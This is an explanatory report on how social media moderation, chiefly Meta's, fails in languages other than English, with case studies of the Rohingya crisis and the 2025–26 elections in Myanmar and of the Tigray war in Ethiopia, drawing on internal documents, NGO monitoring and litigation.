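# Failures of social media moderation outside English: evidence from elections in the Global South

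## How platforms moderate posts and advertisements, and why language matters

Content moderation is the process by which a social media company decides whether to remove, restrict, label or leave up what users and advertisers publish. Companies rely on written rules, software that scores posts, complaints from users and paid human reviewers, all of which depend on language. The best-documented failures outside English occurred around elections and ethnic violence in the Global South, a shorthand for the countries of Africa, Latin America and most of Asia. The fullest records come from Myanmar, Ethiopia, Kenya, South Africa, India, Bangladesh and Brazil. Most of these records concern Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram, Threads and WhatsApp, which also publishes a fairly detailed account of its procedures. The procedures for Facebook and Instagram do not apply to WhatsApp, which encrypts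 private messages.

### The path of a post

Meta's *Community Standards* apply worldwide, but the company treats the US English version as the primary document because it is the most up to date. Suppose a user in the Philippines sees a Tagalog post that insults members of a religious minority a week before an election. If the user checks a translation of the standards to see whether the post is allowed, they may be reading an older version of the rule.

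Once a post goes up, a program called a classifier scores how likely it is to break a rule. Meta writes that in most cases the post either clearly breaks a rule or clearly does not, and the software can decide alone. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) described automatic decisions in areas where a violation was highly likely. When the platform finds a violation before any user reports it, the industry calls this proactive detection. Doubtful posts go to a human reviewer, usually employed by a contractor.

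Meta ranks posts for human reviewers by severity (whether the post could lead to harm), virality (how fast people are sharing it) and the likelihood that it breaks a rule. Software estimates that likelihood, so a poor classifier also produces a poorly ordered queue. Ranking by virality may also put small languages at a disadvantage, since a post can reach most speakers of one and still spread far less than a popular post in English.

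A user who sees the post can report it, but a person may not review the report, because software also decides some of them. User reports have mattered more since January 2025. According to its *Human rights report* (2026), Meta then focused its automated systems on illegal and high-severity content and began to wait for a user report before acting on less severe violations. It may still switch on proactive detection of hateful posts in countries in crisis, as it did in Libya.

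If the Tagalog post reaches human review, the system sends it to a Tagalog speaker, in the Philippines or in another time zone. Meta itself gives this example, and adds that reviewers of nudity don't need to know a particular language. According to Meta's *How review teams work*, reviewers use a tool for Meta's staff and contractors that highlights slurs by region, and they can pass hard cases to specialists. Much of this work is now moving to large language models (LLMs), general text models that a company can give a written policy and ask whether a post violates it. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports a target of 90% for some formats.

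Users can appeal when a platform removes their posts. A few disputes reach the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to work independently of the company. The board issues binding rulings on cases and non-binding recommendations on policy.

### Advertisements

Meta reviews advertisements before anyone sees them. According to its *Introduction to the Advertising Standards*, the review starts automatically when the advertiser places the order and usually ends within 24 hours. It relies mainly on software and may cover an advertisement's images, video, text and targeting, as well as the web page it links to. Meta can review the advertisement again after it goes live. Advertisers can edit a rejected advertisement or ask for another review. Meta concedes that its process may not detect every violation.

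The rules for advertisements are stricter than those for posts. The advertising version of Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy bans slurs even in contexts where ordinary users may write them. Outside researchers test moderation by submitting an advertisement that breaks the rules, waiting to see whether the platform approves it, and cancelling it before it runs. The company cannot easily excuse an approval, because it had the full text and time to review it. But advertisements and posts go through different systems, so a failure in one does not give a failure rate for the other.

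### Two errors that pull against each other

Platforms routinely leave up content that breaks their rules (a missed violation) and take down or restrict content that doesn't (a wrongful removal). Defending its record during the war in Ukraine, Meta accepted in *Why Claims of Bias in Our Content Review Process Are Wrong* (2023) that there would always be "things we miss and things we take down by mistake".

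The two errors are linked because raising the score at which software removes a post reduces wrongful removals but misses more violations. Suppose, with invented figures, that people publish 100,000 posts a day in some language and that 1,000 of them break a rule. At a threshold of 0.6, the classifier catches 800 of the 1,000 violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,000 posts, which makes 990 wrongful removals. More than half of the posts it removes break no rule. At a threshold of 0.9, it wrongly flags only 0.1%, or 99 posts, but it catches 400 violations and misses 600. To reduce both errors, the company needs a classifier that better distinguishes violations from permitted posts, or more people to review the posts that score between the two thresholds.

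The confidence threshold for removing a post matters in languages the software handles poorly, because the scores of harmful and harmless posts overlap more and any threshold produces more errors. In 2025, Meta tuned its systems to require "a much higher degree of confidence" before removal. If the same threshold applies in every language, software that rarely assigns high confidence scores to posts in Amharic or Burmese will rarely remove posts in those languages. Software that assigns high scores wrongly will remove harmless posts.

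### What counts as hate speech and disinformation

Hate speech is an attack on people because of a protected characteristic such as ethnicity, religion or sex, though no definition is universally accepted. The United Nations' *Hate speech, mis- and disinformation* uses a broad working definition that covers any communication with "pejorative or discriminatory language" about people because of who they are. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy is narrower. It covers direct attacks on people, not on concepts or institutions, based on a fixed list of characteristics. The list includes ethnicity, race, caste, religion, national origin, sex, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability and serious illness, but not political affiliation. Where parties follow ethnic lines, an insult to a party's voters may also be an insult to an ethnic group. Meta allows for this by treating some local words as proxies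 for a protected group, which requires somebody who knows those words.

Disinformation is false information that people spread with intent to deceive; misinformation is the usual word when the intent is unknown. These definitions are also contested. According to a report by the United Nations Secretary-General, some UN agencies apply "disinformation" to harmful falsehoods whatever the motive, while the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, Irene Khan, requires an intention to cause serious social harm. Khan told the UN Human Rights Council in 2021 that there is no clear line between fact and falsehood, or between intent and lack of intent, and that parody and uncertain knowledge are hard to place in either category.

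For the gravest hate speech, international law has a more exact test. The UN human rights office, OHCHR, held expert workshops in Vienna, Nairobi, Bangkok and Santiago in 2011, and the experts adopted the Rabat Plan of Action in Morocco in October 2012. OHCHR's *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013) contains the text. It interprets a treaty duty of states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence, and proposes six factors for deciding when such speech is a crime:

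- context, meaning the social and political situation at the time;
- the speaker's position and standing with the audience;
- intent, for which negligence or recklessness is not enough;
- content and form, including how direct and provocative the speech was;
- reach, which covers the size of the audience, the frequency of the message and whether listeners had the means to act;
- likelihood of harm, including how imminent it was.

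On the last point, a court must find a reasonable probability that the speech would succeed in inciting action, even if no action followed. The *One-pager on “incitement to hatred”* (2022) adds that a statement should meet all six parts to count as an offence.

An accurate translation can leave out most of what a moderator needs to judge whether a post is dangerous. In an invented example, a post translates as "The guests should go home before the rains." A lodge owner might write it because the road floods. A candidate might write it in a district where "guests" is the local name for families who came from another region two generations ago, and where the vote falls just before the wet season. The English is accurate in both cases, but it does not show that expulsions followed the last election, who wrote the post, or whether the writer is forecasting, threatening or quoting someone else's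 threat to condemn it. The wording is polite, and only someone who knows the idiom will recognise it as an order. The platform can count how often the post is shared, but the danger depends on who reads it and what they are ready to do.

Experts wrote the Rabat Plan's test for courts, which can call witnesses, unlike reviewers working through a queue or automated classifiers. *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (Human Rights Myanmar, 2026) notes that Facebook nevertheless describes its rules as informed by the plan, though they also let the company remove some speech that international law protects.

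### What makes a language hard to moderate

A low-resource language is one with little digital text or labelled data for training and testing automated systems. Hausa is low-resource despite having tens of millions of speakers in West Africa. Labelled data means posts that a competent reader has marked as breaking a rule or not. Meta trains its software on each decision its reviewers make, which helps languages that already have many reviewers. Where there are few reviewers, they produce few labels, so the software stays weak in that language and finds fewer of the posts that could improve it.

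The way people ordinarily write adds to the difficulty. A classifier trained on the standard form of a language may fail on a dialect that uses different words for the same insult. Young people in Nairobi mix Swahili, English and other Kenyan languages within a sentence, so software built for only one of them misses part of the meaning. Many Hindi speakers type in Latin letters with no standard spelling, so the word for "no" may appear as *nahin*, *nahi* or *nai*. A program trained on newspapers in Devanagari script would not recognize any of these spellings.

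Coded terms are harder still, because they are ordinary words and people change them on purpose. A moderator has to follow local politics to recognise them, and a fluent speaker from another region or the diaspora may miss them. Meta lists among its human rights risks that some languages and dialects are harder to moderate. As a remedy, it cites speech-recognition models for more than 1,600 languages, 500 of them low-resource. These models can transcribe a video, but a person or a program must still judge what the text means. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, from March 2026, says the company's newer systems understand regional code words and slang. But Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports that employees told the Guardian the systems have trouble with nuance, particularly outside English.

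### How many languages Meta covers

Meta discloses its language coverage piecemeal. On interface languages, its rules mention only expression "in dozens of languages". The rules are translated, with the English version taking precedence, but some pages explaining the moderation process are not. Meta showed Georgian readers a notice that a page about reviewers, with text dated January 2022, was not yet available in their language. Lithuanian readers of *How review teams work*, with text dated November 2024, saw the same notice above the English text.

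Facebook (2018) said its reviewers covered over 50 languages and that it did not expect them to rely on Google Translate. The January 2022 page still listed over 50. An undated Meta page lists more than 80 languages and over 15,000 reviewers. None of these totals shows how many people work in each language, so a language with two reviewers counts the same as one with a thousand. European Union law has forced platforms to publish more detailed figures for European languages.

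Meta announced in March 2026 that its newer models for automated moderation cover the languages "spoken by 98% of people online", whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. The new figure does not show how many languages are covered. Many people in Africa and Asia speak both a large language and a small one, so a Kenyan who posts in Kikuyu but also knows Swahili could count as covered even if the models do not cover Kikuyu. A system can also accept text in a language but classify it inaccurately.

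### Why elections add pressure

Correcting a moderation error is of little use after an election. If a false notice about polling stations stays up for three days, or an appeal takes a week, the vote may be over before the platform acts. McSherry (2026), in *Social Media When Elections Are Close*, describes the criticism Meta drew when it suspended a major political Instagram account for hours on October 17, 2026, during an early voting push in the United States. Meta called the suspension a mistake. A delay of hours would matter less at most times of year, but this campaign lost part of the voting period.

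Elections increase both the volume and the danger of posts. Meta expects threats against candidates, attempts to keep people from voting, and surges in spam and user reports. Its hate rules also change during elections, which it treats as periods of heightened tension when an attack on a belief or institution may be likely to contribute to imminent harm to the people associated with it. Reviewers must make this finer judgement when they have the most to read. In 2025 Meta prepared for votes in Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire, Tanzania, Myanmar and the Philippines, among others, and Cameroon alone has more than 200 languages.

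### Who checks the platforms

Most outside tests come from advocacy groups, sometimes working with journalists or academics. They submit test advertisements, and they also collect posts and track what happens to them. Human Rights Myanmar searched Facebook, Telegram and TikTok for a year from August 2025. It waited a month before reporting the posts that were still online, and appealed rejected reports where the platform allowed it. It assessed company conduct against the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which firms should identify, prevent and address human rights harms they cause or contribute to.

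Such groups campaign for a cause and choose what to look for. The Myanmar sample came from keyword searches, recommendations and referrals, so it cannot show how common hate speech is. When a post disappeared, the researchers could not tell whether software had removed it, a user had reported it or the author had deleted it. They also judged posts by international law instead of Facebook's rules, so some posts that they counted as hate speech and Facebook left up may not have broken those rules. A platform could settle most of these doubts from its own records.

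## Myanmar: from the attacks on the Rohingya to the 2025–26 elections

Myanmar is the best-known case of moderation failing outside English. In August 2017, after a Rohingya armed group attacked security posts, the army began what it called clearance operations against the Rohingya, a largely Muslim ethnic minority from western Myanmar. Soldiers and civilians killed thousands of people, and more than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh. Before and during this violence, hate speech against the Rohingya was common on Facebook, and the army secretly posted some of it.

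### Facebook in Myanmar before the attacks

Facebook came to Myanmar in 2011, just before mobile phones became cheap there. A United Nations fact-finding mission wrote in 2018 that for most users in the country "Facebook is the Internet". Rohingya refugees who later sued Meta offer a partial explanation, which the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit set out in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026). They allege that the company arranged for phones sold in Myanmar to come with Facebook already installed, which brought tens of millions of people onto the platform. They also allege that users could post in Burmese but had to report bad posts through an English interface, and that Facebook employed too few competent moderators to monitor the country on its own.

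Steve Stecklow of Reuters found in 2018 that only two Burmese speakers were reviewing problem posts for Facebook in early 2015. By June 2018, a contractor in Kuala Lumpur had about 60 people doing this work, or one for every 300,000 users in Myanmar.

Software could not easily make up the difference, partly because people typed Burmese in two incompatible encodings. An encoding assigns a number to each character. Unicode is the international standard, but most phones in Myanmar used a local font called Zawgyi, which gave some of the same numbers to different characters and stored characters in a different order. For example, Zawgyi stores the Burmese vowel *e* before its consonant, where it appears in writing, while Unicode stores it after. A message typed in one system therefore looked garbled on a phone set up for the other.

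Like the phone, a classifier trained on Unicode text can't interpret a slur typed in Zawgyi, and a search for the slur in Unicode won't find the Zawgyi version. Engineers have to detect each post's encoding and convert it before any other step, but short posts contain little evidence of their encoding. Myanmar began an official switch to Unicode only in October 2019, two years after the attacks.

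### The military's hidden network

*Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024), by the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, contains the most detailed evidence about who was posting. The Mechanism, a UN body that gathers evidence for criminal courts, examined posts published by 43 Facebook pages between July and December 2017, starting 55 days before the attacks on the security posts. Most of the pages had no visible tie to the army, and some covered celebrity news and popular culture. But many had the same creators, administrators or editors, and they regularly posted from internet addresses that the army also used. Several pages often posted identical material within minutes of each other. The investigators concluded that the pages formed a single network with clear ties to the military.

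The UN team classified 10,485 items on these pages as hate speech, according to The Jakarta Post's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024). That is about 57 a day. The figure counts only the posts the team judged hateful, so it does not show what share of the network's output they made up. Human Rights Myanmar misreads it as the number of posts the team reviewed. In the statement *Reports on Myanmar Military’s Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech Campaign* (2024), Koumjian, the head of the Mechanism, mentions one post that drew more than 200 comments calling for people to shoot or kill Rohingya or drive them out of Myanmar for good.

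Facebook took down all 43 pages in August 2018, a year after the clearance operations began. It removed six because of their links to people or organisations it had banned over serious human rights abuses, and the other 37 for "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", its term for networks that mislead people about who runs them. It did not cite its hate speech rules for any of the 43. This suggests that the failure in Myanmar was not purely one of language. Better classifiers might have caught individual posts, but finding the network required someone to look for it. That person would not have needed Burmese to spot shared administrators, shared internet addresses and simultaneous posting, and Facebook held all of those records in 2017.

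### Whether Facebook caused the violence

The Mechanism's investigators established that the army ran a coordinated hate campaign on Facebook while it was attacking the Rohingya. They do not claim in their summary that the campaign caused the attacks or made them larger. Human Rights Myanmar goes further when it credits the Mechanism with documenting "Facebook's role in the atrocities".

Other bodies have made stronger claims. The UN fact-finding mission, which preceded the Mechanism, identified more than 150 public accounts, pages and groups that regularly spread hate speech against Muslims or the Rohingya. It called the role of social media significant, and its chair, Marzuki Darusman, called it "determining". Amnesty International's *Myanmar* (2022) concluded that Meta's algorithms promoted content inciting violence and that the company "substantially contributed" to the harm the Rohingya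 suffered. Amnesty used that phrase, which follows the language of the UN Guiding Principles, to assign responsibility, not to estimate how many attacks would have happened anyway.

Such an estimate would be hard to make because soldiers carried out much of the violence under orders, and the army had persecuted the Rohingya for decades before Facebook arrived. The online campaign may have influenced the decision to attack less than it influenced civilians' willingness to join in or approve. To test this, researchers would need to compare places where people saw more of the material with places where they saw less, using exposure records that only Meta holds.

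Schissler's *Beyond Hate Speech and Misinformation* (2024) raises a different objection, that most analyses of the case consider only content that describes the Rohingya negatively. Schissler argues that any account of what causes violence has to include a wider range of posts and conduct. A rumour that a village is about to be attacked, for instance, may push people towards violence without describing anyone. Schissler still holds that hate speech warrants action whatever its causal effect. This seems right, and it means the case for moderating in Burmese does not depend on how much Facebook contributed to the killings.

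### Facebook's admission and its promises

Facebook commissioned its own assessment from Business for Social Responsibility, a non-profit consultancy, and published it in November 2018. The consultants wrote that Facebook had "become a means for those seeking to spread hate and cause harm" and that there were links between posts and offline violence, but that the relationship between the two was "not fully understood". Facebook accepted that it had not done enough to stop people from using the platform to incite violence, but did not concede that it had caused the attacks. It promised better moderation.

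Facebook soon said that it had acted on around 64,000 pieces of content from Myanmar under its hate speech rules and had found 63% of them before any user reported them, according to TechYes (2018). Civil society groups in Myanmar had already disputed similar claims, saying that they had found and flagged messages that Facebook credited its own systems with finding. The percentage also covers only the posts Facebook acted on, not all the hate speech on the platform. If there had been 640,000 hate speech posts from Myanmar, Facebook would have acted on a tenth of them and could still have reported the same 63%.

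Later evidence suggests slow progress. On April 30, 2020, Facebook removed another network, which it attributed to members of the Myanmar police. DFRLab's *Inauthentic anti-Rohingya Facebook assets in Myanmar removed* (2020) reports that many of the network's pages and accounts had stirred up hostility to the Rohingya before, during and after the 2017 attacks, so they had stayed online for 20 months after the first round of removals. Facebook still had trouble detecting hate speech and misinformation in Myanmar in 2021, according to internal documents described in The Star's *Hate speech in Myanmar continues to thrive on Facebook* (2021). In 2022, Facebook's advertising review approved test advertisements that incited violence against the Rohingya. In May 2026, Meta took down 109 pages, profiles and groups linked to the military government, according to a Mizzima news item carried alongside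 BNI's *Report says digital platforms failed Myanmar independent media during junta elections*.

### The lawsuits against Meta

In December 2021 Rohingya refugees filed a class action against Meta in California, seeking at least $150 billion. Reuters' *Rohingya refugees sue Facebook for $150 billion over Myanmar violence* (2021) reported that British lawyers sent the company notice of a parallel claim at the same time. The California plaintiffs accused Meta of negligence and of selling a defective product. They argued that Facebook's ranking system promoted hateful posts because people reacted to them, and that the likes and comments encouraged the posts' authors to write more.

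No court has ruled on whether these allegations are true. According to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide*, the district court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs sued about three years after the assessment Facebook had commissioned, missing a two-year time limit. On April 28, 2026, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on a different ground, Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, which bars claims that treat an online company as the publisher of what its users write. Under the court's earlier decisions, publishing includes choosing which posts to show to whom and failing to moderate them. The plaintiffs argued that Myanmar's law should determine whether the company was immune, but their expert could not find a case there about a social media company.

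The plaintiffs had also complained that users could report posts only through an English-language interface. In 2025 the same court had allowed a claim against Twitter about its reporting tools, reasoning that a duty to provide such tools does not necessarily treat the company as a publisher. The plaintiffs might have relied on that decision, but they mentioned the interface just once in their opening brief and did not explain in their reply how Section 230 affected it, so the judges held that they had forfeited the argument. It therefore remains open whether an American platform can be liable for offering no way to complain in the local language.

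All three judges also wrote or joined opinions saying that their court had read Section 230 too broadly. In May the plaintiffs asked for a rehearing before 11 of the circuit's judges (MediaPost, *Court Urged To Reconsider Meta Liability Over Recommendations*). Meta opposed the request (Curley, 2026, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*), and it was still pending in early June.

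### What happened to 232 posts

Independent monitoring of hate speech in Myanmar shrank after the military coup of February 2021, as groups closed or lost their funding. Human Rights Myanmar's study, which ran from August 2025 to July 2026, is therefore one of the few recent checks on whether Facebook's 2018 promises had lasting results. Using the Rabat Plan's six factors, the group judged 612 posts serious enough for international law to allow or require their restriction. Of these, 301 were on Telegram, 232 on Facebook and 79 on TikTok. The group tracked the Facebook posts in detail.

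On Facebook, 57% of the posts targeted the Rohingya and a third targeted Muslims in general. On Telegram and TikTok, 47% targeted women and only 9% targeted the Rohingya. The group sorted the posts into six forms of abuse, and almost two-thirds of the posts fell under more than one.

| Form of abuse | Share of the 232 Facebook posts | Gone within a month, before the group reported anything | Still up at the end |
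|---|---|---|---|
| Mockery and slurs about identity | 75% | 59% | 32% |
| Accusing a whole group of crime or terrorism | 61% | 59% | 39% |
| Invented events, fake quotes or false context | 22% | 47% | 42% |
| Comparing people to animals, disease or filth | 14% | 59% | 25% |
| Sexualised humiliation | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| Incitement to imminent physical harm | 1% | 0% | 100% |

The second-to-last row represents about a dozen posts and the last row two or three, so their percentages mean little. The table also understates incitement. When the researchers found a particularly dangerous post, they reported it at once and left it out of the data, because it would have been wrong to watch it for a month. All the posts excluded for this reason incited physical harm. The study therefore cannot show how well Facebook handles the most dangerous posts, only how it handles the far more common ones that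 mock the Rohingya or call them all terrorists without urging anyone to do anything. A classifier trained mainly to recognise threats would miss most of these more common posts.

The researchers first left the 232 posts alone for a month, and 132 disappeared. Some users may have deleted their own posts, so moderation removed at most 132 in that time.

They next reported the remaining 100 as hateful speech, from ordinary accounts inside Myanmar with no visible tie to the group. Facebook removed 3, rejected 89 and never decided on the other 8. The group appealed all 89 rejections. Facebook granted 13 appeals, turned down 68 and left 8 without an answer. At the end, 84 of the original posts (36%) were still up. (One of the study's charts gives 140 deletions after the first reports, but with 97 posts remaining the figure must be 135.)

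Facebook removed 16 posts after the group intervened, 13 of them only on appeal. It reversed its first decision in roughly one in six of the appeals it decided, which suggests that the first decision was often careless. Most people who report a post probably don't appeal, and without appeals the group would have had only three posts removed.

Facebook's rejection rate for valid reports from Myanmar may be lower than 97%. The 100 posts were probably harder cases, because they had already been up for a month in which the software could have caught them and other users could have complained. Reports of newer posts may succeed more often. Human Rights Myanmar argues that posts meeting its legal standard should generally violate Facebook's rules too, but its category of collective accusation includes attacks on people for their political identity, which those rules do not protect.

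Human Rights Myanmar's study had no comparison group in English. If Facebook removed only three of 100 month-old hateful posts reported in English, the fault would lie with its reporting system everywhere, not with its handling of Burmese. Meta publishes only worldwide enforcement figures, so outsiders cannot use them to compare the two languages. Its worldwide removals of hateful content also fell steeply after it changed its policy in January 2025. Human Rights Myanmar notes that its findings fit this trend but does not claim that the policy change caused them.

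### Rejected after exactly 96 hours

Facebook took a median of 4 days to decide on a report and 6.5 days to decide on an appeal. The posts stayed up in the meantime, and most people who see a post do so soon after it appears.

The timing of the rejections was also strangely regular. Facebook rejected most of the reports exactly 96 or 120 hours after the group submitted them, and most of the appeals after exactly 156 hours. This happened in more than 100 submissions. Facebook answered the successful reports and appeals, and some of the rejected ones, at irregular intervals.

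Human Rights Myanmar suggests several explanations. Facebook may process reports in batches, move them through queues with fixed stages, or set time targets for its reviewers. Or, to stop the backlog from growing, it may automatically close reports at a deadline even if no person or program has properly assessed them. The group says it can neither confirm this last explanation nor rule it out.

The timing suggests that each report had its own timer. These reports were submitted at different hours but waited the same length of time. A batch job usually runs at a set time of day, so the waits would have differed. But a timer could also delay a decision that a reviewer had already made. If so, acceptances should have arrived on the same schedule as rejections, and they did not. This is only weak evidence for automatic closure, because there were just 16 acceptances to compare. Meta could resolve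 the question by disclosing whether anyone opened the reports before the deadline.

If Facebook does close reports this way, the practice would most affect languages with few reviewers, where queues are longest. It would also distort the company's data by counting unread reports as reviewed and rejected. If Facebook then used those decisions as training labels, it would be training its software to treat the reported posts as acceptable.

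### Independent media during the military's elections

The military government held elections between December 2025 and January 2026, in the middle of that year of monitoring, and much of the outside world dismissed them as a sham. Most independent news outlets had moved abroad after the coup, and they relied on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok to reach readers at home. For *The impact of digital platforms on Myanmar’s media during the 2025–6 elections* (2026), Human Rights Myanmar surveyed senior staff at 44 outlets that it was helping with digital problems at the time.

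All 44 said that platforms had deleted some of their journalism. Of these, 76% had lost photographs, 59% videos and 20% plain text. The deleted material was most often about violence. Editors said that platforms often removed pictures of the aftermath of air strikes and army raids, apparently treating them as violent content instead of news. Meta has an exception for posts whose public interest outweighs the risk of harm, and evidence of attacks on civilians by a government seeking votes seems to qualify. But someone has to recognise what a picture shows before applying the exception, and a classifier that detects blood or bodies can't tell whether the picture was posted by a reporter documenting an attack or a soldier boasting about one.

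Other deletions had less obvious causes. One editor had used pictures of citizenship cards to illustrate how officials were leaving ethnic minorities off the voting lists. The platform removed them, presumably under its privacy rules. Another editor lost pictures of partly clothed refugee children in displacement camps. In that case the platform may well have applied its rule as written, since rules against showing children undressed are strict for good reason. Of the outlets, 27% had news about military officials removed as impersonation, and 30% lost material to copyright complaints. Those in the second group believed that supporters of the military had filed some of the complaints falsely to get reporting taken down.

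Another 30%, or about 13 outlets, had posts removed under rules against hate speech, often for reporting on groups such as the Rohingya or on discriminatory speeches by the military. In the same months, Facebook was leaving up posts that mocked the Rohingya and called them terrorists. Both errors can occur at once because a news report about hate speech usually repeats the hateful words, while a hateful post may contain no slur. Changing the threshold for removal would reduce one error only by increasing the other.

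Most of the outlets (88%) had appealed against deletions, and 82% called the process useless. Three-quarters had received notices that gave no specific reason, so they had to guess what to change. One editor said that even when a platform restores a story, "the news is dead by the time the platform replies". During the elections, 79% saw no improvement in wrongful removals, and the other 21% said the problem had become worse.

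The deletions also cost outlets money, because repeated violations can exclude a page from a platform's revenue programmes. Half of the 44 outlets earned nothing from platforms, and 15% of those gave this as a reason. A larger obstacle was that platforms require a registered business and an acceptable bank account, which many outlets in exile can't obtain.

These figures are weaker evidence than the tracking of the 232 posts because they rest on what editors remembered and believed, and nobody checked the deleted items against the rules. The outlets were also receiving help because they had run into trouble, so they may have lost more content than others, although Human Rights Myanmar presents them as illustrative of the whole sector. The 65% that named Facebook as the platform that deleted the largest share of their work may have done so partly because they published most there. The study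 also gives the proportion of outlets that suffered online attacks as 91% in one place and 86% in another. Still, all 44 outlets reported deletions, and several of the examples are specific enough for a platform to verify.

The outlets needed less moderation in some areas but more against threats and the exposure of private information. Eighteen per cent had received death threats, and 13% had seen private details about their staff published online. Threats grew worse as the vote approached, according to 69% of the outlets. Attackers moved to whichever platform enforced its rules least. Threats also extended beyond the internet for staff with families inside Myanmar.

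Human Rights Myanmar wants platforms to replace automated decisions with local reviewers who understand the country's languages and politics. It also asks for a protected list or a fast appeals channel for independent media. A fast channel would help with delays, but a list would require platforms to decide which outlets belong on it. Several pages in the army's 2017 network looked like ordinary entertainment news, so Facebook would need people who know Myanmar well to keep similar army pages off the list.

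## Ethiopia: Facebook's internal documents, the Tigray war and the lawsuit in Nairobi

War broke out in Ethiopia in November 2020, two years after Facebook promised better moderation in Myanmar. The federal government and its allies fought the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), the party that governed the northern region of Tigray, until a truce in November 2022. During the war, people used Facebook to accuse, insult and threaten Tigrayans as an ethnic group. Facebook had already placed Ethiopia among the countries at highest risk of such incitement, but according to its internal documents, it had no software to detect hate speech there. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave the documents to US regulators and Congress in 2021, and a group of news organisations obtained redacted copies.

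### How Facebook ranked countries

At the end of 2019, Facebook's staff sorted countries into tiers to decide how much protection each would get in coming elections. Platformer's *The tier list*, which draws on the Haugen documents, describes four levels.

| Tier | Countries | Protection planned |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Brazil, India, United States | "War rooms" to monitor the network continuously, dashboards to analyse activity, alerts to local election officials |
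| One | Germany, Indonesia, Iran, Israel, Italy | Much the same, with less enforcement of the rules and fewer alerts outside the weeks around the vote |
| Two | 22 others | No war rooms |
| Three | The rest of the world | Review of election material only if moderators passed it up |

Brazil and India were at the top of the list and most of Europe was below tier one, so the list did not simply favour rich countries. Ethiopia, which then expected to vote in August 2020, could have been in either of the bottom two tiers, because Platformer does not name the countries in tier two. A high tier did not guarantee working software. In an undated study of anti-Muslim networks in India, Facebook's investigators wrote that much of the material escaped detection because the company lacked Hindi and Bengali classifiers.

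Facebook kept a separate list of "at-risk countries", where it thought posts might lead to violence. In 2020 the highest level included Ethiopia, Myanmar and Pakistan, and Facebook had no misinformation classifier for any of the three. It had also been trying to place language experts in the countries on its lists. By December 2020 it had managed this in six of ten "tier one" countries and in none of those in tier two. (The election list had only five countries in tier one, so these tiers probably belong to the at-risk list.)

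One reason for the gaps was that Facebook typically needed a year after making a country a priority to build hate speech classifiers and improve enforcement, according to an internal note. The note proposed building classifiers for countries with continuing violence and using quicker tools where the violence was temporary. This is a reasonable way to ration engineers, but it's hard to apply because nobody knows at the start how long a war will last. The Tigray war lasted two years, so if Facebook had begun work on the first day, at its usual pace it would have had a classifier for the second year.

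Money was another reason. In May 2019 Facebook told staff that it would make hate speech harder to report, to reduce the load on reviewers, and would automatically close some reports without resolving them if few people had seen the post or the problem was not severe. According to the announcement, 75% of hate speech reports concerned posts that broke no rule, and reviewers would do better to look for worse violations. The plan makes it somewhat more plausible that Facebook closed reports unread in Myanmar in 2025–26, though the company may have dropped the practice by then.

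### How much effort went outside the United States

The most quoted figures from the documents show how Facebook divided its work against misinformation between the United States and other countries. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that, according to a 2020 summary, 84% of this work went to the United States and 16% to the "Rest of World", which included India and France. An article on thereport.live says the United States received 87% of the global budget for classifying misinformation. The National Endowment for Democracy's *Digital Directions* (2021), citing The Atlantic, says that 13% of the staff hours Facebook spent moderating misinformation went to countries outside the United States. Since 87 and 13 add up to 100, these last two percentages may come from a single figure that reporters described differently. The 84% seems to come from another document or another way of counting.

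None of these figures measures work on hate speech. They also don't compare English with other languages, since the rest of the world includes Britain and Australia, and tens of millions of people in the United States speak Spanish. The 2020 presidential election may have raised the United States' share that year. If the figures count only Facebook's own budget and staff, they leave out the fact-checking organisations it paid, many of them abroad.

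These qualifications don't explain a gap this wide. Only 10% of Facebook's daily users were in North America, according to thereport.live. If the United States had all of those users and 84% of the effort, it received about 47 times as much effort per user as the rest of the world. With 87% of the effort, the ratio is 60. There is no reason to expect equal spending per user, but the costs of moderation suggest spending more per user outside the United States, because a classifier for a language costs roughly the same to build however many people speak it, and most of the languages are outside the United States.

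Miranda Sissons, Facebook's director of human rights policy, defended the ranking. She told Platformer that dividing resources this way followed the UN Guiding Principles, which ask companies to weigh the scale and severity of a harm and whether they can remedy it. Sissons said that ideally the rules and the software would cover every country where Facebook operates, and added that native speakers reviewed posts in more than 70 languages, while the United Nations works in six. The company also monitored the world for signs of instability so that it could act in low-ranked countries. Facebook said it had invested $13 billion in safety and had more than 40,000 people working on it, according to The Daily Beast's *These Are the Most Damning Bits From ‘The Facebook Papers’*.

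Facebook itself assessed Ethiopia as one of the worst risks. The Guiding Principles allow a company to deal with the worst risks first, so they cannot explain why Ethiopia had no hate speech classifier. Worldwide totals do not show how much of the money or how many of the workers Ethiopia got.

### What Facebook could review in Ethiopia

The four most spoken languages in Ethiopia are Oromo, Amharic, Somali and Tigrinya. The Oversight Board's *Alleged crimes in Raya Kobo* records that Meta told the Board in 2021 it had human reviewers for all four. Meta named only Amharic and Oromo as languages in which it proactively detected hate speech in Ethiopia. An Amharic classifier was working by late July 2021, when it flagged the post at issue in that case. Press reports from that autumn saying Ethiopia had no classifiers therefore probably describe an earlier period, which may have included the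 first months of the war.

The missing classifier for Tigrinya, the main language of Tigray, was not the most serious gap for Tigrayans, because people inciting Amharic speakers against them would usually write in Amharic. It mattered more for people whom Tigrinya speakers might threaten. Without a classifier, a threat in Tigrinya would generally stay up until a user reported it, and reporting was harder in parts of the north where the fighting cut off communications.

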